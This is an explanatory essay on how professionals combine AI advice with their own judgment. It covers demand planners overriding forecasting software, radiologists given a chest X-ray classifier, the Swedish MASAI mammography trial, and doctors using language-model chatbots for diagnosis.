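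Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 lay people the same four questions, including two about world events. The professionals treated advice differently from the lay people, giving it little weight whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an algorithm. Comparing the two labels is close to the test for distrust described in the first section, and the professionals showed no particular dislike of computers. Planners are experts too, so a company would probably gain little by passing off its software's forecasts as a colleague's.

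Discounting the advice seems to have been a mistake here, though it isn't always one, since an expert may know more than her adviser. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's, while with human advice the two groups did about equally well. But the accuracy comparison covers only three events, one of which happened after the advice had put its chance at 12%. The evidence that experts discount advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that doing so makes their forecasts less accurate.

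McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, looked for a similar reaction at work. They combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners lowered forecasts that had been too high and raised those that had been too low, and they reacted more strongly when the errors came from a system labeled "AI". They also made smaller changes as the system improved. The label therefore had some effect, but much of what looks like distrust was a response to the software's performance.

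### How to tell a justified override from aversion

Planners who often override the software are not necessarily averse to it. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 units, but a planner who knows of a promotion enters 900, and the company sells 870. She was right to give the software's number little weight. John Aloysius, one of McKinley's co-authors, advises planners to change the forecast only when they know of a special event that the system has no data on, such as a supplier strike, a weather event or a competitor running short of stock.

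A company can find out which overrides are justified by saving the software's forecast, the planner's figure and her reason, and later comparing both numbers with actual demand. Each override should be compared with the forecast it replaced, because planners tend to change the forecasts for products that are hard to predict. Comparing these with products they left alone would make the planners look worse than they are. The recorded reasons let the company separate changes made for a promotion from changes made on a hunch. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

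Even real information does not guarantee that an override will help. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele set out the condition in the web appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Let e be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and a the planner's change. The error after the override is e + a. If the planner's changes average out to about zero, the variance of the error changes by

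Var(a) + 2 Cov(e, a)

so overrides reduce it only if Cov(e, a) < −½ Var(a). In words, the planner must lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, reliably enough to make up for the random variation she adds.

Suppose the software's forecast is always wrong by 50 units, half the time too high and half the time too low, and a planner changes every forecast by 40. When she picks the right direction, the error falls to 10, and when she picks the wrong one, it rises to 90. Measured by squared error, she has to be right 70% of the time to break even. If she is right 65% of the time, she has information that the software lacks, but her changes make the forecasts worse. Changing them by only 20 units would improve them.

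The covariance therefore helps to separate the explanations:

- If it is close to zero, the overrides contain no useful information, and aversion or habit is a plausible cause.
- If it is negative but too small, the planner has incremental signal of her own and overreacts to it, which is faulty combination.
- If it passes the threshold, the overrides are on average justified.

Kesavan and colleagues applied the formula to a chain of spare parts shops. The covariance was about −2,065, well past the threshold of −1,181. By the same arithmetic, the ideal changes would have been about 87% as large as the changes the chain's merchants made, so the merchants overreacted only slightly.

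Many other planners do less well. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides typically improved the forecasts for only slightly more than half of the products. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found little evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked, and the planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. A statistical correction for the planners' biases improved the adjusted forecasts.

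An override that fails this test may come from optimism or fear of running out of stock rather than distrust. The expert may also have a different goal. According to IESE Insight, managers at the clothing chain Zara ignored software that recommended clearance prices because they were watching their stock, while the software was designed to maximize revenue over the whole sale.

The test can also make planners who lower a forecast look more accurate than they are. If a planner cuts a forecast from 600 units to 500 and the shop stocks only 500, it can't sell 600 even if customers want that many. The lower forecast will then look accurate because it caused the shortage. Companies that score forecasts against sales instead of demand may therefore overrate their downward overrides.

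### Experiments that allowed, limited or blocked overrides

Field experiments avoid this problem by comparing what the business earns with and without overrides. In the spare parts chain, 24 merchants could override the forecasts for some of 17,476 products, while the software alone handled the rest. Profits were 4.92% higher on average for the products the merchants could override.

The gain was concentrated in a small share of the products. Overrides cut the squared error by more than half for products whose sales were still growing, about 3% of the total, but made almost no difference on average for established products. Kesavan and colleagues also ranked products by gross margin and found that overrides raised profit in the top 30% and reduced it between the 20th and 40th percentiles. The merchants probably paid more attention to the products that earned the most, and growing products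 have a short sales history for software to learn from. Yet the merchants also overrode forecasts for 79% of the established low-margin products, where overriding brought no clear gain in profit.

Overrides do not always raise profit, even in this line of business. In an earlier experiment at a car parts retailer, they lowered profit by 5.77% overall, although they raised it for products in their growth stage.

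If only some overrides are worth making, a company can limit them. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An AI system decided how much of each product to stock. The researchers randomly assigned workers to have no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine.

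| Compared with no overrides | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No loss |

The limit kept about two-thirds of the saving in stock and avoided the lost sales. Workers chose better products to override when they had only two chances, and experienced workers gained the most. They already had useful information, but with unlimited overrides they also made harmful changes. Nobody had to retrain them or tell them which products to choose, which may be an advantage because *Forecasting* describes a laboratory experiment in which guidance on when to adjust a forecast did not help. The follow-up experiments on algorithm aversion also suggest that people will accept a limit if they keep some control.

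A company can instead try to pick out the bad overrides itself. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested this with prices rather than demand forecasts, at a firm where algorithms set most prices and managers could change them. Their first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of the work, reports that profits rose significantly when the company blocked changes that a forecast of profit margins had marked as likely to do badly. The company could therefore identify some harmful changes before they took effect. The result does not show that managers' changes were harmful in general, because the experiment targeted the least promising ones.

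Planners' advantage over the software may also shrink. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent, built on a language model, that revises the statistical forecast and must support each change with evidence. An agent with access to the promotion calendar could make many of the overrides that planners now justify by citing that calendar. Planners would still have something to add when they knew of an event that nobody had written down.

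## Radiologists given an accurate X-ray classifier

A company's records show the software's forecast and the planner's revision, but not what she would have forecast alone. Without that, it is hard to tell whether she distrusts the software or combines its forecast badly with what she already knows. Agarwal and colleagues collected the equivalent data in radiology by having 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average their estimates did not become more accurate.

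The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers published in 2019. They trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays to estimate the probability of common findings. One of these is airspace opacity, a patch of lung that looks white because it contains something other than air, such as fluid, pus or blood. The image may not show which. Pus from pneumonia is likely if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there was no cough. CheXpert uses only the image, while a radiologist usually has some of the patient's history too, so the two together could in principle do better than either alone.

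### Four versions of the same task

The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. For each finding, they used a slider to give a probability and, unless they had ruled the finding out, decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

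The researchers arranged the readings in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

In the two smaller groups, each radiologist judged the same cases with and without the aid, a comparison that company records lack. The two-week gap was meant to make the radiologists forget the AI's earlier predictions, and it seems to have worked. Their assessments moved towards a prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

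Checking the answers was harder because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients whose X-rays look worrying, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers instead had five chest specialists at Mount Sinai judge every case from the X-ray and the patient's history, and counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the specialists.

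Before they started, participants saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to pass a short quiz. Some, chosen at random, could also win a $120 bonus, and their chances rose with their accuracy. The bonus made no significant difference. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results.

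### Better information without better answers

CheXpert's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates raised the AUROC to 0.88. The AI therefore offered most participants additional information, and they also had information that was missing from its predictions.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they were not ignoring it. Yet their average distance from the specialists' verdict did not change significantly, and they took about 4% longer over each patient. Seeing the clinical history reduced their distance from the verdict by 4%. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the history, because the specialists had read it too. The history brought no improvement when the standard was instead made from other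 participants' readings of the X-ray alone.

The AI made little difference on average because its gains and losses offset each other. It helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. About 48% of radiologists improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would.

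Few participants made the usual complaint that the aid added nothing. In a survey at the end, 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Of the 104 who commented on the AI, 57 called it helpful. Like the bail commissioner in Dane County, the radiologists viewed the aid favorably even though it produced no measurable improvement.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends a good deal on whose judgment is used as the standard. When the researchers replaced the specialists' verdicts with the average judgment of other participants who had not seen the AI's predictions, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, though this standard favours unaided radiologists. The finding about AI assistance depends less on the standard. The average effect of assistance ranged from a 3% improvement to a 9% deterioration across the standards used.

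### Two mistakes in weighing the evidence

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who updates correctly. The comparison is easiest in odds, where a probability of 75% is 3 to 1. A person who updates correctly multiplies her own odds by the likelihood ratio of the AI's output, which is how many times more often the AI gives that output to patients with the condition than to patients without it. Because she has already looked at the X-ray, she needs the ratio for patients whose X-rays look like this one to her. The model allows for people who weigh the two sources differently:

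log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(own odds)

Here b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own. Correct updating means that both equal 1. The model defines three mistakes:

- Automation neglect means giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own (b is less than d).
- Automation bias means giving it too much (b is greater than d).
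- Signal dependence neglect means using the AI's likelihood ratio for patients in general, as if its reading had nothing in common with one's own.

Automation neglect on its own wastes information but does no harm. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50% and would order treatment above 60%. The AI adds new evidence of 3 to 1, so the correct estimate is 75%. If she gives this evidence half its proper weight, she arrives at 63% and treats, which is right. If she gives it a quarter, she arrives at 57% and does not treat, so she is no worse off than without the AI. Her estimate moves in the right direction but stops short, so whenever it crosses her threshold, the correct estimate does too. This holds if she gives her own evidence its full weight.

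Automation bias, or giving the AI's output too much weight, can make a radiologist's decisions worse than they would be without the AI. If she starts at 50% and the AI's new evidence favors disease by only 1.3 to 1, the correct probability is 57%, but giving that evidence double weight brings her to 63%. If the threshold for treatment lies between those two figures, she treats a patient she should have left alone.

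Signal dependence neglect can also do harm. Suppose the odds of disease are even before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's each favor disease by 3 to 1. If both readings are based only on the same shadow, the second adds nothing and the probability of disease stays at 75%. If she treats them as independent, she multiplies 3 by 3, gets odds of 9 to 1, and puts the probability at 90%. If she orders a biopsy only above 80%, adding the AI's reading leads her to order one that the evidence does not justify. Most real pairs of readings fall somewhere between full dependence and independence.

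The same mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist gives one patient a 50% chance of having it. The AI usually also gives about 50% for X-rays that look this suspicious, but it gives 30% for this one, so she should lower her estimate. But 30% is also twice the average for all patients, and if she forgets that the AI's prediction is based on the same X-ray she read, she will count it as further evidence of disease. The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average estimate, although correct updating would have lowered it.

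Agarwal and colleagues could not directly observe what the radiologists took into account. To work out how much the AI's output really added, they trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from each radiologist's unaided estimates and the AI's predictions. They then tested which version of the formula best predicted what the same radiologist reported when she saw the AI's predictions. The version in which radiologists ignored the dependence fitted much better than those in which they allowed for it. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists also showed automation neglect.

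The researchers also sorted the judgments by what ignoring the dependence would do to the AI's evidence.

| If the radiologist ignores the dependence, the AI's evidence | Share of judgments | Change in her estimate when she saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Looks no stronger than it is | 25% | 9.5 points closer to the specialists' verdict |
| Looks stronger than it is | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
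| Points in the wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by each group's share, so the average effect was close to zero. Correct updating would have brought the estimates closer in all three groups.

With the estimated weights, the radiologist in the example of two 3-to-1 readings would end up with a probability of about 78%. That is slightly too high if the readings are fully dependent and much too low if they are independent. Her two mistakes partly offset each other. A hospital that only persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI more would move their estimates towards 90%, which could make their decisions worse.

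The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence that the radiologists ignored dependence. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for general over- or underconfidence before fitting the model, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. The version of the model that ignored dependence still fitted best. A low weight on the AI also doesn't prove distrust in the sense of algorithm aversion, because nobody showed the radiologists the same predictions under a colleague's name. They may also have misunderstood what the AI's percentages meant, and the model cannot distinguish that from an error in combining the percentages with their own estimates. Too little weight on the AI could not by itself have made the radiologists' estimates worse when the AI's predictions were uncertain, so faulty combination fits this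 experiment better than distrust does.

### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own evidence, a hospital can give each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, seeing its prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does better still. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist does better than the AI, and does best without seeing its prediction. A radiologist who sees the prediction is therefore the best choice in few cases.

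The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed finding. If a radiologist's time costs $10 per case and missing an airspace opacity costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If a miss costs much more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, this division would reduce errors and save about $4.90 of their time per case. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly should see the prediction in many more of the cases that came to her.

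These figures were calculated from recorded answers, and no hospital tried dividing cases between the AI and radiologists this way. The calculation also treats one finding at a time, whereas an AI may be confident that a patient's heart is normal but uncertain about his lungs. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that the AI had kept the easy cases. The calculation assumes that a radiologist doesn't know what the AI predicted, but she could roughly infer it from being given the case.

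One of the experiment's co-authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since argued for separate roles for AI and radiologists in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three arrangements they propose. The AI can prepare the case before the radiologist interprets it, the radiologist can interpret it before the AI drafts the report, or the AI can handle some cases alone and pass the rest to the radiologist. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test the proposal.

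### How far the result reaches

Agarwal and colleagues first released their findings in 2023, when the classifier was already several years old. A newer one would probably be more accurate and might also use the clinical history. More cases should then go to the AI alone, and radiologists who gave it too little weight would lose more accuracy. But it would still use the same X-ray as the radiologist, so she could still count the same shadow twice.

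The participants had little opportunity to learn how their accuracy compared with the AI's. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before, but they knew this one only from the introductory material, and nobody told them after each case whether they or the AI had been closer to the specialists' judgment. A radiologist who worked with the same system for a year and saw the biopsy results might find that its uncertain predictions seldom help her, but the experiment gives no evidence on that. The cases were also historical, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

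The form of the output may matter as well. If the classifier gives only a 40% probability of airspace opacity, the radiologist can't see which part of the image produced that number, so she can't easily check whether the AI responded to a shadow she has already considered. She could check if the classifier also marked that part of the image.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

A Swedish trial used AI differently and had better results. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or a procedure in which an AI decided how many radiologists would read the images.

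*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. Radiologists knew the score from the start but read the images before turning on the AI's marks, which showed suspicious areas and were available only for scores of 8 and above. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, the instructions told radiologists to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists made every recall decision.

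Figures from the first 40,000 women in the AI group show how well the scores separated them.

| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

A second radiologist would have had to read thousands of low-scoring mammograms to have much chance of finding a cancer that the first had missed. Among women whose mammograms scored 10, one in 14 had cancer, so a second opinion was far more likely to be useful.

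The full results come from two papers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers that radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

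| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, though this could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The result met the researchers' goal of showing that the AI procedure would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers.

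Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of this rise came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, and a few might never have harmed the woman, which raises the worry of needless treatment. However, Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the researchers plan to follow the women through the next round of screening. It is still unknown whether fewer women die.

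MASAI's design avoids much of the problem in the chest X-ray experiment. The software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists before they opened it, so the saving in work does not depend on how anyone combines probabilities. The radiologist saw the software's marks after her own first look, and they pointed to places she could examine again. If she had already judged a lump harmless, she knew that the mark referred to the same lump.

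Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's predictions is probably not enough by itself to help radiologists gain more from them. The 35 radiologists who read 50 chest X-rays without the AI and then with it gained no more from it than the others did.

MASAI did not keep the two sources of judgment completely separate either. The radiologists knew the risk score while they read the mammograms, and Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence them. They expected radiologists to become more cautious about recalling women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones. A radiologist who is already suspicious of a shadow could therefore still count the high score as independent evidence. The false alarm rate suggests that this did little harm overall.

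The scores, the marks or the instruction about the highest-risk women must have helped radiologists find more cancers, because removing the second reader from most mammograms cannot explain the increase. Some assisted radiologists therefore evidently benefit. The trial tested all of these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Allegretto reports that the researchers are now running the AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists read low-risk and high-risk images with and without it.

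Two other studies in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, test some of the AI's roles separately. In the Korean study AI-STREAM, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8% without a significant change in recalls. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with an AI did not reduce the number of cancers found, and the AI alone found about as many as two radiologists. MASAI had no group in which the AI read alone, so it measured the gain over the usual human reading but could not test for complementarity.

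A radiologist in the trial would have had trouble noticing the benefit. In the AI group, radiologists found one extra cancer for roughly every 800 readings. At 5,000 readings a year, that is about six extra cancers, and she would have no way of knowing which six she would otherwise have missed.

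## Doctors given a chatbot for diagnosis

CheXpert gave the radiologists a probability without reasons. A chatbot built on a large language model can suggest several diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, and answer follow-up questions, so a doctor has more to check her reasoning against. Yet in an early randomised trial, doctors with a chatbot did about as well as doctors without one, and the chatbot alone did better than either group. Doctors benefited more in later trials but still did not outperform the AI alone.

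### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American doctors in late 2023. About half were still in training, and most worked in internal medicine. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, and all 50 could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate.

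Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Of the 19 points available, three were for plausible diagnoses, twelve for the findings, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. The scorers did not know which group a doctor was in.

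The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). They took a median of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

### Why the doctors gained so little

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not measure why the doctors failed to match the chatbot. Evidence for each proposed explanation therefore has to come from side results and later trials.

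Doctors may have used GPT-4 as a search engine, asking general questions such as the common causes of a rash, when they could have pasted in the whole case and possibly got a diagnosis for that patient. All 22 doctors whose chat logs survived had used the chatbot, but 29 of the 50 participants used language models less than once a month, and the researchers gave participants no training. More regular users scored five points higher with GPT-4 and the others scored no higher, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

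The researchers also refined their prompt over several attempts before they tested GPT-4 alone. This may explain part of the gap, but doctors using GPT-4 can do well without such a prompt. In another trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five patients, again with or without GPT-4. The chatbot raised their scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The assisted doctors did about as well as GPT-4 alone, but took about two minutes longer per case than the unassisted doctors, or 40 minutes over a day with 20 patients. A gain of 6.5 points is within the first trial's margin of error, so the two results may differ less than they seem to.

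GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers, because the cases had never been published. The cases may still have suited the model, because clinicians had already picked out the relevant facts and written them up. That could explain why the model scored so well, but not why doctors with access to it gained so little.

The scoring may have favoured the model too. Twelve of the 19 points were for listing findings. A chatbot can do this thoroughly in seconds, while a doctor with limited time may write down only the most important ones. Some of the gap between 92% and 76% could therefore reflect fuller answers rather than better diagnoses.

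Finally, doctors may have kept their first diagnosis whatever the chatbot suggested. The trial can't show whether they did, because they did not record a diagnosis before consulting the chatbot. Two later trials asked some participants to record one first.

### Who gives an opinion first

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave the same six cases to 70 other doctors and scored their answers the same way. They set up GPT-4 with standing instructions to act as a diagnostic partner, and showed the doctors how to paste in a whole case. They randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with their usual resources, then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI gave its own analysis and compared it with theirs, and the doctors could then revise their answers.

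Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. The others scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores.

No separate group worked without AI, so the 75% comes from the second group's first answers. Their seven-point gain may partly reflect the chance to look at the case again. The ten-point advantage of the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first is stronger evidence, because it comes from a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

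The AI helped doctors with the final diagnosis and next steps, as well as with listing extra findings. Doctors who answered before consulting it gained about 1.3 points per case afterward. About 0.6 of this came from the final diagnosis and next steps, which carry only four of the 19 points. Their scores on those two parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The order made no clear difference to the total score, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than the others on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This may be because the doctors' answers influenced the AI, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of cases, when a doctor had pasted in her three initial diagnoses, the AI's analysis included all three 48% of the time. When the AI had received only the case, its diagnoses included all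 three given by a doctor in the other group 3% of the time.

An AI that repeats a doctor's ideas gives her less new information, and its agreement may make her too confident. Software could prevent this by running the model on the case alone and withholding the result until the doctor has answered. Without this safeguard, the problem could easily arise. German general-practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically formed their own view first and then used a language model to check it. If they include that view in the prompt, the check may be less independent than it looks.

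In both groups of Everett and colleagues' study, at least 95% of the doctors said they would use the tool in their daily work, and at least 96% said its recommendations had made them more confident. They were volunteers, and 91% had been open to using AI for complex reasoning before the study, so other doctors might be less enthusiastic.

The better results fit both the search-engine explanation and the prompt explanation. The trial cannot separate them because it changed both the instructions to the model and the way doctors entered a case. Its participants also had more practice with generative AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first trial.

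### Correct suggestions that doctors rejected

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether doctors keep their first diagnosis. In the trial, 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France, each received up to ten difficult kidney cases and could list up to three possible diagnoses per case. The 44 doctors in the control group worked without AI. The other 53 gave their answers, saw a fixed suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5, and could then revise them.

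The doctors' answers included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1%.

Before they saw the AI's suggestions, doctors in the AI group were right in only 25.4% of cases, well below the control group. The two groups had similar backgrounds, so doctors who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers. Comparing the AI group's answers before and after the suggestions would show a gain of 32 percentage points, while the randomised comparison shows a gain of 20.

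In 178 of the AI group's answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, although they could list three diagnoses and so could have added GPT-5's suggestion without dropping their favourite. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion.

Doctors may have rejected a correct suggestion because they distrusted AI, or because they considered the suggestion and wrongly found it implausible. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not present the same suggestions as a colleague's. Bentegeac and colleagues cite interviews by Kerman and colleagues, who found that physicians tend to filter AI output through their existing reasoning. One of the German trainees described a similar attitude: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."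 This protects a doctor from bad advice in areas she knows well. But if she is wrong because she knows little about a disease, she will also find it hard to recognise the right answer when the AI suggests it.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first (average score) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
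| Everett and colleagues, doctor's opinion first (average score) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 (correct diagnosis among three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The gain was probably larger in the kidney trial because the model was newer, the cases were harder for the doctors, and every doctor in the AI group saw a suggestion without having to ask for it. Another likely reason is that the control group had no other resources to consult, whereas the control group in the first trial could use Google and UpToDate.

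Training may help as well. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course on using AI. Those with a language model then scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%. These figures do not show how much the course contributed, because doctors with lower starting scores also have more to gain from a good model.

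In the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians with a model's advice outperformed those without it, but how much they gained depended heavily on the format of the advice. The model's standard output raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

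### How far AI alone has pulled ahead

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it also presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

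1. The physician or AI reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. She or it can then ask questions, examine the patient or order tests.
3. A second language model, which has the full case, releases only the findings requested. If the published case doesn't include a test, this model makes up a plausible result.
4. When the physician or AI commits to a diagnosis, a third model grades it from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, meaning that it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

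MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. They rank the likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost, and check the work for errors.

In the new results, reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the journal's cases. Physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right in 80% and physicians in 47%.

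A gap this wide makes it more likely that an AI's output contains something new for the doctor. Suppose she is right in 36 of 100 cases and the AI in 83. The AI then has the correct diagnosis in at least 47 cases where she does not, and in more if it misses any that she gets right. For the emergency cases, the minimum is 33 in 100. When a doctor and an AI are equally accurate, the minimum is zero, because they may be right about the same patients.

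The minimum number of cases that a model gets right and a doctor gets wrong has grown as models have improved. In the 2025 version of the study, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right in 49% of the journal's cases, and OpenAI's newer o3 was right in 79%. Out of every 100 cases, GPT-4o would have been right in at least 13 that a doctor with 36% accuracy got wrong, and o3 in at least 43. Because of how the simulation grades answers, these differences would usually affect treatment too.

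If a doctor worked through many such cases with MAI-DxO and reported that it added nothing, a lack of useful information in its answers would therefore be an unlikely explanation. She might not have read them, or might have rejected correct diagnoses, as the kidney specialists did. She would also need a way to recognise the 17 cases in 100 where it is wrong. The study measured physicians and the AI separately, so it did not test whether physicians could do this.

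### From simulated cases to the ward

The gap could be much smaller on a hospital ward. The journal's cases are unusually difficult, whereas most patients have illnesses that doctors recognise. If a doctor is right about 95 of 100 routine patients, even a perfect AI can correct her on only five. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the physicians in the test were not specialists working together, but a hospital generalist can call a specialist about a puzzling patient.

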